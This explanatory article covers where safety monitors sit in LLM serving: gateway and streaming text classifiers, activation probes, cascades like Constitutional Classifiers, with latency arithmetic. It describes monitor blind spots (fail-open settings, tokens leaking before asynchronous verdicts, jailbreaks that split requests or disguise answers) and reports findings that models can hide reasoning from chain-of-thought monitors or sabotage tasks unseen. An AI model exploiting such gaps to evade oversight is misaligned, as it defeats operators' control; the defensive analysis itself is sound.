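# Where safety monitors can be attached when large language models are served

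## How a served model answers a request, and what a monitor can read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Most people who use one send a prompt over the internet to a company's servers, which run the model and return its reply. Some prompts ask for help with a crime, and some replies contain private data or instructions that the company does not want its model to give. Companies therefore attach programs called safety monitors to their servers to check the traffic and flag or stop some of it.

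A text classifier is a separate model that judges the text of the prompt, the reply or both. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads the numbers the served model computes while producing a reply. A log is a record of requests and replies that people or programs review later. Each of these needs an attachment point, a place in the serving system where a monitor can read data or stop a request. Text is easy to access, but the model's internal numbers are hard to read live, which *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) attributes to serving infrastructure that wasn't designed for it.

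Three questions help to judge any attachment point. What does the monitor see there, when can it act, and whom does it delay?

### The running example

A user of a company's assistant pastes in a few pages of text and asks a question about them. The prompt is 8,192 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every user's message, accounts for 6,144 of these tokens, and the other 2,048 are new. The reply is 512 tokens long, and the model takes 20 milliseconds (ms) for each step.

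The model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, arranged in 36 layers. These are the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a real model from the Chinese developer Qwen, which has published its configuration file. It is small compared with the leading companies' models, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Most of the figures below are higher for larger models.

### From the gateway to the scheduler

The request first reaches a gateway, the server that receives outside traffic and passes it on to the machines that run models. In the standard design from Kubernetes, an open-source project for running software on clusters of machines, the gateway chooses a pool of machines that serve the right model. A component called the endpoint picker then picks a machine from that pool, using data such as which machines already hold work from similar prompts, and the gateway forwards the request to it.

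The prompt is still plain text at the gateway, so a text classifier is easy to add there. Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service* explains how to make the gateway send each prompt to Model Armor, Google's screening service, before any model runs. A blocked prompt uses no computing on the model's own chips, but the check takes about 250 ms and delays harmless requests too.

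The request then goes to the serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model on the chips. Two common engines are vLLM and SGLang. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. A front-end server splits the text into tokens, replaces each with a number and gives the request an identifier. The request then joins a waiting queue. The engine repeats a loop in which its scheduler chooses which requests to advance, the model runs once for all of them together, and the engine appends the new tokens and checks whether any reply has finished. Each pass through the loop is called a step, and the requests that share a step form a batch.

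### Prefill, and the numbers a probe reads

The model first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, in a phase called prefill. One run of the model's layers over a set of tokens is called a forward pass.

Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector they received, so the layers pass along a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector that a layer computes for one token is an activation, or hidden state. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for running probes inside serving engines, describes the residual stream as the standard place to probe. Earlier research had found traces of truthfulness and of deceptive behaviour there.

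An activation depends on the tokens up to that point and not on later ones. As Schmitt-Ulms states in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, a hidden state is therefore valid only together with the text that precedes it. The same word produces different activations in different prompts. A probe at token 3,000 cannot detect a request that the user makes at token 8,000, and the last prompt token is the first place where a single vector can reflect the whole prompt.

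Activations for a long prompt take up a lot of memory. In the example, each activation vector takes 8,192 bytes at 2 bytes per number. The vectors for the full prompt take 67 megabytes (MB) for one layer and 2.4 gigabytes (GB) for all 36. Schmitt-Ulms gives a figure of 268 MB for four layers of a prompt this long and calls it impractical to return that much in an ordinary response. The engine doesn't need most of these vectors after the next layer has used them, and it reuses their memory. A probe therefore has to read them, or something has to copy them, during the forward pass. Otherwise the operator must run the text through the model again.

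The engine does keep something else. Attention compares each new token with all earlier ones by means of two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values, and recomputing them at every step would be wasteful. So the engine stores them in a KV cache. In the example, each layer has 8 groups ("heads") of keys and 8 of values, with 128 numbers in each head:

2 (keys and values) × 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes per token

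The cached keys and values take up about 147 KB per token, or 1.2 GB for the prompt. This is exactly half the size of the activations across all layers. The model derives keys and values from the activations, but they are different numbers, so a probe trained on the residual stream cannot simply read the cache instead.

At the end of prefill the model uses the last token's final vector to choose the first token of the reply.

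### Decode, and why it is limited by memory

Decode produces the rest of the reply, normally one token per request at each step. The newest token goes through all 36 layers, where attention looks up the earlier tokens in the KV cache, and the model then chooses the next token. In the example, this happens 511 times because prefill has already produced the first token.

Prefill and decode run the same layers but strain different parts of the chip. The example model's weights take up about 16 GB, and the chip has to fetch nearly all of them from memory in every forward pass. During decode for a single user, the chip uses each 2-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual range at one to two. In a prefill of 2,048 tokens, the chip uses each fetched weight for all 2,048 tokens,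 which raises the ratio to around two thousand operations per byte.

Whether that is a lot depends on the chip. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte at which both are fully used. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives 74 for Nvidia's H20. Prefill performs far more operations per byte than that, so its main limit is arithmetic speed, while decode performs far fewer and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Arithmetic speed has been outgrowing memory bandwidth for years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

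Batching helps because each weight, once fetched, can serve every request in the batch. Gordic notes that, up to a certain batch size, a step for ten tokens takes about as long as a step for one. Batching helps less with the KV cache, because each request has to read its own. Thirteen requests like the example, with no text in common, would together have a KV cache as large as the model's weights. In the case study in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, decode with a batch of 64 requests still performed only about 11 operations per byte. At that ratio, the H20 uses 12% of its arithmetic capacity while its memory runs at 80%.

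The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when prompts are very short (around 64 tokens) or very long. Very large batches bring decode closer to being limited by arithmetic. The example is in the ordinary range, where the rule holds.

A probe's arithmetic adds very little to the model's computation. A weighted sum over one activation takes about 8,000 operations, compared with around 15 billion for the model to process the same token. Copying and waiting can slow generation, because each decode step must wait for the previous one to finish and any delay in the loop delays the whole batch.

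### The stream back to the user

The engine turns each new token back into text and passes it to the front-end server, which usually sends it on at once. This is called streaming, and two measures describe how fast it feels to the user. Time to first token is the wait before the reply starts, including any time in the queue and all of prefill. Time per output token is the average interval between later tokens. In the example it is 20 ms, so the reply takes 10.2 seconds from its first token to its last. Yu and colleagues measured a shorter interval, about 7 ms, for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, with no monitor attached.

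A text classifier can also attach to the stream, but it can read only what the model has written so far, and the words that make a passage harmful may come later. An exchange classifier has more context because it judges the reply together with the prompt. Some gateways do not check streams at all. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor screens complete replies but not streamed ones. A company that turns on streaming to make its assistant feel faster would lose that check on replies without getting an error message.

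A monitor outside the engine can stop a reply by cutting the stream. The engine would then keep computing tokens that no one receives, unless the front-end server also sends it an abort message, which vLLM accepts. A probe inside the engine uses the same abort. Khatri reports that in vLLM the abort takes effect at the next step at the earliest, so the engine generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the abort.

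The engines' own logs record errors, memory use and timings, as Yu and colleagues point out, but nothing of the model's internal state. Operators can also log the text of prompts and replies, which takes a few tens of kilobytes for the example request. Storing every layer's activations for the same request would take about 2.6 GB, so logs are likely to contain text and little else. Microsoft filters content on its Azure OpenAI service and also monitors the service for signs of abuse. This kind of monitoring can detect behaviour that no single exchange would reveal.

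### Waiting for the verdict

An inline monitor holds the response until it reaches a verdict. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the response, so the user may read the text before the verdict arrives. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for the same text filter. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of the reply until the filter has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once the filter finds something. At 20 ms per token, a verdict that takes 250 ms arrives twelve tokens late, which hardly matters for an essay but can be enough to reveal a whole password.

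Where a monitor sits determines which users wait for it. When a text filter holds back a chunk, the engine keeps running and only that user waits. An inline probe holds up the forward pass, so every request in the batch waits. Khatri estimates the added time per step as the number of activations the probe reads, multiplied by the time to copy out and evaluate each one. If this takes 1 ms for a probe on one layer, each step in the example lasts 21 ms, and the reply ends half a second later, as do the replies to other users in the batch.

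Asynchronous probes avoid this only while they keep up with the model. Khatri tested one on GPT-2, a small model, running on a laptop. The probe took 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, and its queue held four activations. When the queue discarded activations that did not fit, the model ran at full speed, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait for room in the queue, the probe missed none, but the median time to the last token rose from 3 seconds to 6.

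Monitors also crash and time out, so operators have to decide beforehand whether the system should fail open, letting the response continue unchecked, or fail closed, stopping the response. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked text is worse than a truncated reply. Google Cloud's gateway fails closed by default, and the user gets a generic server error, or a broken connection if the reply has already begun. However, the sample configuration in the same guide turns on failing open, so an operator who copies it overrides the default. An asynchronous monitor in effect fails open, because the system sends text before the check finishes. A queue that discards activations also fails open for the activations it discards.

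Timeouts also need care. One of Khatri's sample configurations stops the request if a probe takes longer than 250 ms. That probe runs once, at the last prompt token. A probe that ran on every reply token with the same limit, and was set to let the response continue after a timeout, could add two minutes to the example if it hung each time. Khatri's library therefore counts consecutive failures, and after five it takes the probe off that setting and logs a warning.

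For the running example, the attachment points compare as follows.

| Attachment point | What the monitor sees | When it can act | Whom it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier at the gateway | The prompt as text | Before the model runs | This user, before the first token |
| Text classifier on the stream | The reply so far, with the prompt if the operator supplies it | Before a chunk leaves if inline, some tokens later if asynchronous | This user if inline, nobody if asynchronous |
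| Probe during prefill | Activations of the prompt tokens that the model computes | Before the reply starts if inline | The whole batch if inline |
| Probe during decode | Activations of one more token per step | From the next step on | The whole batch if inline, once per step |
| Log | Whatever the operator chose to keep | After the reply, against the account or later requests | Nobody |

### Five techniques that change the picture

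Production systems add techniques to this basic design to save time or money, and five of them matter for monitors. With continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the rows of numbers in a forward pass belong to a changing set of users. In speculative decoding, a fast draft method guesses several tokens ahead and the served model checks them together, so it computes activations for some tokens that never reach the reply. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache of text that many prompts share, such as the 6,144-token system prompt, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Disaggregation puts prefill and decode on separate machines and sends the KV cache from one to the other. Finally, many companies serve one model on mixed hardware, with chips from several vendors and different number formats, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations.

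## Classifiers that read text outside the serving engine

Most of these techniques hardly affect a text classifier that runs outside the serving engine. It works the same way regardless of how the engine batches requests or which chips the model runs on. Its main difficulty is timing, because a reply arrives piece by piece.

### Four positions for a text classifier

The earliest place for a classifier is in front of the model, where it can reject a prompt before the model computes anything. A classifier there can't detect harm that appears only in the reply, such as private data that the model outputs in answer to an innocent question. Microsoft estimates that the filters on its Azure platform add about 50 to 100 ms of latency at each point where they scan text.

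The model may also read more than the classifier checks. By default, Azure's filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm check the user's latest message, so a request spread over several messages may get through. In the running example, the pages the user pasted could contain hidden instructions to the model, which Microsoft calls an indirect attack. Azure has an optional check for this, but the application must first mark the pasted pages as a document.

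A classifier can also run during prefill, while the model is still processing the prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, that receives the prompt at the same time as the assistant. Suppose prefill takes 300 ms and the classifier takes 250 ms. Running the classifier first would delay the first token from 300 ms to 550 ms, while running it in parallel with prefill adds no delay. Blocking a prompt then wastes some prefill work, but no text reaches the user if the server holds the first token until the classifier returns its result. The benefit shrinks if prefill gets faster. If the engine reuses a cached system prompt and processes only the 2,048 new tokens, prefill might take 75 ms, and the user would wait another 175 ms for the classifier.

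A classifier that reads the output stream can stop a reply partway through. It can't take back text the user has already received, although some applications can delete that text from the screen.

The last position is after completion, when the classifier can judge the whole reply. If the server has held the reply until then, the check can still keep the user from seeing any of it. *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guide to its guardrail software, describes this as the default. F5's security gateway for AI traffic does the same on its main endpoints. Even when the client asks for a stream, the gateway collects the streamed reply and returns it in one piece. In the example, holding the reply would leave the user with an empty screen for more than ten seconds. If the server has already sent the reply, the verdict can only lead to action against the account or later requests.

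Waiting for the full reply before checking it is less of a problem when the reply is a command for another program, such as an instruction to delete a file. No reader is waiting for the text, and the command does nothing until the program runs it, so a check just before then can prevent the harm.

### Holding a chunk or sending it at once

Suppose the server splits the example reply into chunks of 32 tokens and holds each chunk until a classifier clears it. If every token, including the first, takes 20 ms and the classifier takes 50 ms per chunk, the first chunk is complete after 640 ms and the first text appears after about 690 ms. Without the check, it would appear after 20 ms.

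Later chunks don't add to this delay, because the engine generates each one while the classifier checks the one before it. The user gets a burst of about two dozen words every 640 ms, and the complete reply arrives only 50 ms later than it would without the classifier.

If the server sends each token at once, the reply starts after 20 ms, but the verdict on the first chunk still arrives at 690 ms. By then the server has sent 34 tokens and is 10 ms from sending the next. About 35 tokens of a harmful passage reach the user before the verdict if the passage starts with the chunk's first token, and about three if it starts with the last. In the second case, the classifier has read only one token of the passage and may well clear it, and the next verdict comes 32 tokens later.

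For a chunk of *n* tokens, the first text appears after 20*n* + 50 ms if the server holds each chunk until the classifier has checked it. If the server doesn't hold chunks, about *n* + 2.5 tokens reach the user before the classifier finishes. Smaller chunks reduce both numbers until the classifier can't keep up. With two-token chunks, the engine finishes a chunk every 40 ms, so a classifier that handles one chunk at a time and takes 50 ms for each falls further and further behind.

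### The cost of rereading

A classifier that judged each chunk alone would miss a passage that spans two chunks. It would also miss a reply, such as "yes, you can double the dose", that is harmful only as an answer to a particular question. An exchange classifier, which Anthropic uses in the newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers, avoids both problems.

Rereading the prompt and the reply so far at every chunk is expensive. The example reply has 16 chunks. The first check reads 8,192 + 32 tokens, the second 8,192 + 64, and so on:

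16 × 8,192 + 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 131,072 + 4,352 = 135,424 tokens

The served model processes about 8,700 tokens for the same request. Even a classifier an eighth of its size, with 1 billion parameters, would do almost twice as much arithmetic, not counting attention.

Nearly all of this processing is repeated. If the classifier keeps its own KV cache between checks, it processes the prompt once and each reply token once, or 8,192 + 512 = 8,704 tokens in total. This works only for classifiers that read from left to right, as most language models do, because new text then doesn't change the results for earlier text. Classifiers that also relate each word to the words after it have to start again whenever the text grows. The cache takes up memory until the reply ends, and each check has to go to a machine that holds it.

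An operator can also give the classifier less to read. Leaving out the company's system prompt reduces the uncached total to 37,120 tokens. Checking only the reply reduces it to 4,352, but then the classifier doesn't have the question that the reply answers.

### What commercial products do

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure's filter by default releases a reply only in chunks it has already checked. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which is guaranteed to signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs. That is about 250 tokens, or half of the example reply, using the common rule of thumb of four characters per token for English.

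Microsoft at first offered the asynchronous filter only to approved customers. According to its newer guide, *Content streaming*, all customers can now turn it on. The guide recommends the default mode for uses like customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses like internal development tools.

The asynchronous filter reports how far it has checked, so an application can remove text that violates the rules. In one of Microsoft's sample responses, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and when the block arrives, it covers 991 characters. Microsoft also advises developers to check the filter results for an error object, which means that the filters didn't run. An application that ignores this object could show unchecked text without anyone noticing.

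The asynchronous mode of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, also doesn't support masking of sensitive information. Masking replaces a phone number, for example, with a placeholder before the text is sent. For Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the interval between checks to 50 characters by default. At that interval, the example reply would need about 41 checks. Larger intervals mean fewer calls to the filter but larger chunks.

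NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit uses much larger chunks. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default is 200 tokens, and each check also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. Three checks cover the example reply and read only 612 tokens in total, but the classifier can't connect a passage with anything in the reply before the 50 reread tokens.

When a developer turns on streaming, the toolkit by default sends each chunk before checking it. This saves only the time the check takes, because the toolkit still waits for a whole chunk to accumulate. In the example, 200 tokens would appear together after 4 seconds, and checking them first would delay them by only 50 ms. The default makes more sense when the check is a call to a large model that takes a second or more.

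The timings in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* are hard to reconcile with this procedure. NVIDIA sent 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and measured a mean time to first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming at the default settings and 3.68 seconds without streaming. GPT-4o is unlikely to have filled a 200-token buffer in half a second, so either many replies were shorter than that or the text was released before the buffer was full. NVIDIA doesn't give the length of the replies. An operator who needs a reliable figure would need to measure it on their own traffic.

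According to NVIDIA, the toolkit generates and checks the entire reply before the user receives any of it when streaming is off. The table shows the example under several of these settings, assuming each check takes 50 ms.

| Product and setting | First text appears after | Text that can get out before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, asynchronous filter | 20 ms | About 250 tokens |
| Bedrock agents, 50-character interval, if each chunk waits for its check | About 310 ms | None |
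| NeMo Guardrails, streaming defaults | 4.00 s | 200 tokens |
| NeMo Guardrails, same chunks checked first | 4.05 s | None |
| NeMo Guardrails, no streaming | 10.29 s | None |

"None" applies only to text that the classifier recognises as harmful. A passage that it misjudges gets out in every mode.

### Guards that judge every token

Some recent guard models classify text one token at a time rather than in chunks. The server sends each output token to the streaming version of Qwen3Guard as soon as the assistant produces it, and the guard labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. The guard has two small classification layers, one for the prompt and one for the reply's tokens.

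Such a guard has to keep pace with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a guard called StreamGuard, compares the guard's average decision time with the served model's average time per token. In its example, the model produces a token every 20 ms. A guard that needs 10 ms per token always finishes before the next token arrives, but one that needs 25 ms falls another 5 ms behind with each token. At the end of a response of about 500 tokens, the slower guard still has about a hundred tokens to read, which takes another 2.5 seconds.

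Judging every token also creates more opportunities for false alarms. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tests streaming guards under a rule that counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, with each error independent of the others. Under this rule, it would stop 40% of harmless 512-token replies. A classifier that checks 16 chunks with the same error rate per verdict would stop 1.6%. The real difference is probably smaller because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, but a token-level guard still needs a much lower error rate per verdict to be usable.

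It is hard to measure exactly how quickly these guards react. *Predict, Don't React* measures timing with a benchmark that marks the sentence where unsafe content begins, not the exact token, so a difference of a few tokens between two guards may not mean that one reacts faster.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks the reply sentence by sentence, holding text in a buffer while it waits. In its tests, it was better than existing guards at detecting unsafe content early, and it could still judge complete replies. In the running example, a 25-token sentence takes half a second to write, so the delay would be similar to that of the 32-token chunks, but the classifier gets a complete thought to judge.

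Some streaming guards need the same access to the engine as an activation probe. SCM, one of the guards in *NExT-Guard*'s comparison, typically probes hidden states during decoding. Guards that read tokens depend less on the served model, but compatibility is still an issue because models split text into tokens differently. *Predict, Don't React* turned Qwen's tokens back into text at each step so that guards with different tokenizers could read the same passages.

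### A separate guard model compared with probes

A separate guard model needs its own memory and computing time. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured how much in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* by comparing three guard models with probes on the served model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the guard setups, the guard classified the prompt before the served model processed it. The probes used activations from the served model's own forward pass.

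The simplest probe averages the activations or takes their largest values, first across tokens and then across layers. The scoring probe learns how much weight to give each token and layer. The attention probe, a small network with up to 35 million parameters, also compares tokens with one another and layers with one another.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Prompts per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
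| Served model alone | 26 ms | 37.8 | 6.5 GB |
| With averaging (pooling) probe | 30 ms | 33.7 | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring probe | 31 ms | 32.4 | 6.7 GB |
| With attention probe | 40 ms | 24.8 | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88 ms | 11.3 | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100 ms | 10.0 | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123 ms | 8.1 | 22.8 GB |

Llama Guard 3 added 97 ms of latency, and the attention probe added 14 ms. Llama Guard 3 also used 16 GB more memory, which could otherwise hold the KV caches of other requests.

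However, the test conditions favour the probes. Meyoyan and Del Corro processed one prompt at a time and had the served model generate a single token. For a reply of 512 tokens, an extra 97 ms is less than 1% of the total time. The two larger guards also had more than twice as many parameters as the model they protected, whereas companies usually serve models much larger than their guards. Running the guard in parallel on another chip would reduce the added delay, but only by about 26 ms in this test because the served model finished so quickly.

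The prompts were also short, at most 512 tokens. All three probes use activations from every token and layer, which take up about 2.4 GB for the example prompt. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that long inputs may cause memory problems.

The best probe's F1 scores were close to those of the guards. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On WildGuardMix, a large collection of safe and harmful requests, the attention probe scored 88.6 and WildGuard 88.9. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the attention probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard 70.8. The probes that need less compute did worse in this test. The scoring probe's F1 was 64.8, compared with 80.5 when it was trained on ToxicChat, and the averaging probe's was 53.3, compared with 73.5.

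Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that probes may fail without warning on new kinds of harm or new attack methods. They say that where threats change quickly, a dedicated guard model may still be necessary despite the extra resources it needs.

### What the text doesn't show

The strongest practical argument for text classifiers is that they work independently of the served model. NVIDIA could test its toolkit on GPT-4o even though OpenAI doesn't give outside companies access to the model's activations. When an Azure customer assigns a new set of filters to a model, the filters take effect immediately. An operator who learns of a new attack can retrain or replace the classifier without changing the served model or its engine. A company can also move its model to different chips and keep the same classifier.

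A text classifier can read only what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it if the operator passes it on. But the written reasoning may leave out what matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

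According to a summary of the institute's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models could solve harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing down any working. They were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. This test shows that models can leave content out when told to, but the institute gave no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

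OpenAI researchers also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models whose initial training has made them better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

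How well a text classifier works depends on the harm. It can recognise instructions for making a poison whether or not the model wrote down its reasoning, because the instructions themselves are dangerous. It is less suited to detecting an agent that deliberately does a task badly, because every command may look ordinary and the agent's reason for choosing it may never appear in the text.

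## Activation probes and two-stage screening in deployed systems

An activation probe can use information that never appears in the model's output, and it requires very little computation. But on its own, a probe tends to raise too many false alarms or miss attacks unlike those in its training data. Anthropic has therefore built a system in which a probe selects exchanges to be checked by a classifier that requires more computation, and Google DeepMind has tested a similar arrangement for its Gemini models.

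### From token scores to a verdict

The simplest probe is linear. For each token it computes a score:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the token's activation, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A high score suggests harm.

The probe then has to combine the scores of thousands of tokens into a single classification. Probes differ mainly in how they do this, and therefore in what they have to store from one token to the next.

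A probe that judges each token separately needs no memory, but one odd token can set off a false alarm. Averaging the scores over the whole text makes false alarms of this kind less likely, and the probe only has to store a running total and a count. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use this as their basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. But in a long text, a short harmful passage barely changes the average. Suppose 20 of the 8,192 prompt tokens in the running example belong to a harmful request and score +5, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.985, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

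A moving average gives most of the weight to recent tokens:

new average = α × z + (1 − α) × old average

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. In the same prompt, the average would rise from −1 to 2 at the first harmful token and reach 4.25 at the third. The score for the whole text is the highest value the average reaches, so the probe stores two numbers, the current average and the highest so far. A monitor that acts as soon as the average crosses a threshold only has to store the current average.

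An attention probe learns which tokens matter. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first turns each activation into a new vector, y. The probe has several heads, each with two learned vectors, q and v. A head computes the token's importance, s = q · y, and its value, u = v · y. It then takes a weighted average over all tokens:

A = Σ exp(s) × u ÷ Σ exp(s)

The probe adds up the averages from its heads to get a score.

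This looks expensive for a reply that is still growing, because every new token changes the weight of all the earlier ones. But an appendix to the Gemini paper shows that each head needs to keep only two numbers. One is A, and the other is ℓ, the logarithm of the sum below the division sign. When a token arrives, the head updates both:

new ℓ = log(exp(old ℓ) + exp(s))

β = exp(s − new ℓ)

new A = old A + β × (u − old A)

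β is the new token's share of the total weight. Suppose the first two tokens both have importance 0 and value −1, so A is −1. A third token with importance 3 and value 4 gets 91% of the weight, and A rises to 3.55, exactly what the full formula gives. Keeping the logarithm of the sum prevents the number from growing too large for the chip to represent.

The shortcut works because q is the same for every token. A probe that compares tokens with one another, like the attention probe Meyoyan and Del Corro tested, would have to store data on every earlier token.

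Attention probes can still lose a short passage in a long text. If 20 tokens like the third one above sat among 8,172 ordinary ones, A would be only −0.77. The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced to solve this problem, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = sum over heads of the highest v · y so far

Each head stores one number that can rise but never fall, so harmless text can't dilute the score, but a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to raise it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This requires storing the weights and values of the last ten tokens for each head.

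The table shows how much memory each request needs, assuming ten heads and 4 bytes per number.

| Probe | What it keeps between tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token judged alone | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear, averaged over the text | Running total and count | 8 bytes |
| Linear, moving average | Current average, plus the highest so far if needed | 4 to 8 bytes |
| Attention | A and ℓ for each head | 80 bytes |
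| MultiMax | Highest value for each head | 40 bytes |
| Attention over ten-token windows | Last ten weights and values for each head, plus the highest average | About 0.8 KB |

These amounts are tiny next to the 1.2 GB of KV cache for the same prompt. The difficulty is keeping the numbers with the right request and making sure the probe processes every token exactly once and in order. The types of probe also differ in how well they recover from a mistake. With a moving average at α = 0.5, a skipped token has almost no effect ten tokens later. But if a MultiMax probe skips the one token that would have raised its maximum, the maximum stays too low.

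### The arithmetic of a probe

A probe can read one layer or all of them. A linear probe that reads every layer of the example model has 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 295,000 operations per token. The model takes about 16 billion operations per token, by the rule of thumb of two per parameter, so the probe adds about 0.002% to the computation. A separate text classifier with 1 billion parameters would need 2 billion operations per token, nearly 7,000 times as many as the probe.

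As soon as each layer's activation is ready, the probe can multiply it by the probe's weights for that layer, add the result to a running sum, and let the engine reuse the memory. The probe therefore doesn't have to store all 36 activations. The score is complete only after the last layer.

A linear probe on a single layer needs about one two-millionth as much arithmetic as the model itself. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Neither figure includes the overhead of getting activations out of a fast serving engine, which can be much larger than the probe's own computation.

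Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two methods that reuse the served model's activations but need more compute or memory than a plain probe. A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the question's last token. The served model has to process the extra tokens, which can delay the reply. The other method retrains a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. This copy has its own attention, so it needs its own keys and values for every token. In the running example, these would take about 34 MB for the prompt, which is small for a server but hundreds of thousands of times more than an attention probe stores.

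Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these methods with separate classifiers of different sizes on prompts about biological weapons. The retrained layer did about as well as a classifier that needs a quarter of the served model's computation. The moving-average probe ranked between classifiers that need 2% and 9%. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6%. However, the people who wrote the test attacks were trying to beat other defences and didn't know about these probes. The researchers warn that probes may do worse against someone who attacks them directly.

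### Constitutional Classifiers, from two text models to a cascade

Anthropic has developed several versions of its screening system since early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, which is named after a written "constitution" that sets out which content is allowed and which isn't. Anthropic used language models to generate training examples from these rules, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the model wrote them.

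The system was meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. According to Anthropic, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer versions. It reports that attackers could get past the original system by spreading a harmful request over harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one trick reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. This range suggests that attackers could find a trick that reduces accuracy even less.

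Anthropic's first improvement was an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt because a disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the question that asked for the disguise. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. The original system used a model of that size only for prompts and a smaller one for replies, so the new classifier increased the compute needed for screening by 50%.

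Adding a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one reduced the computation needed. It was about a third of the size of the main classifier, which was rebuilt from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the main one. Because it never refuses requests itself, it can be set to flag more exchanges than necessary. A false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user unless the main classifier also flags the exchange.

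The average cost of such a cascade is easy to calculate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the formula

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that go on to the second stage. If the main classifier costs 1 unit, the cheap one costs about 1/3:

C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

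The first stage, which reads everything, accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 = 77% of the cascade's compute, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Reducing the main classifier's compute could therefore save at most 23% of the total, so there was more to save in the first stage.

### Putting a probe first

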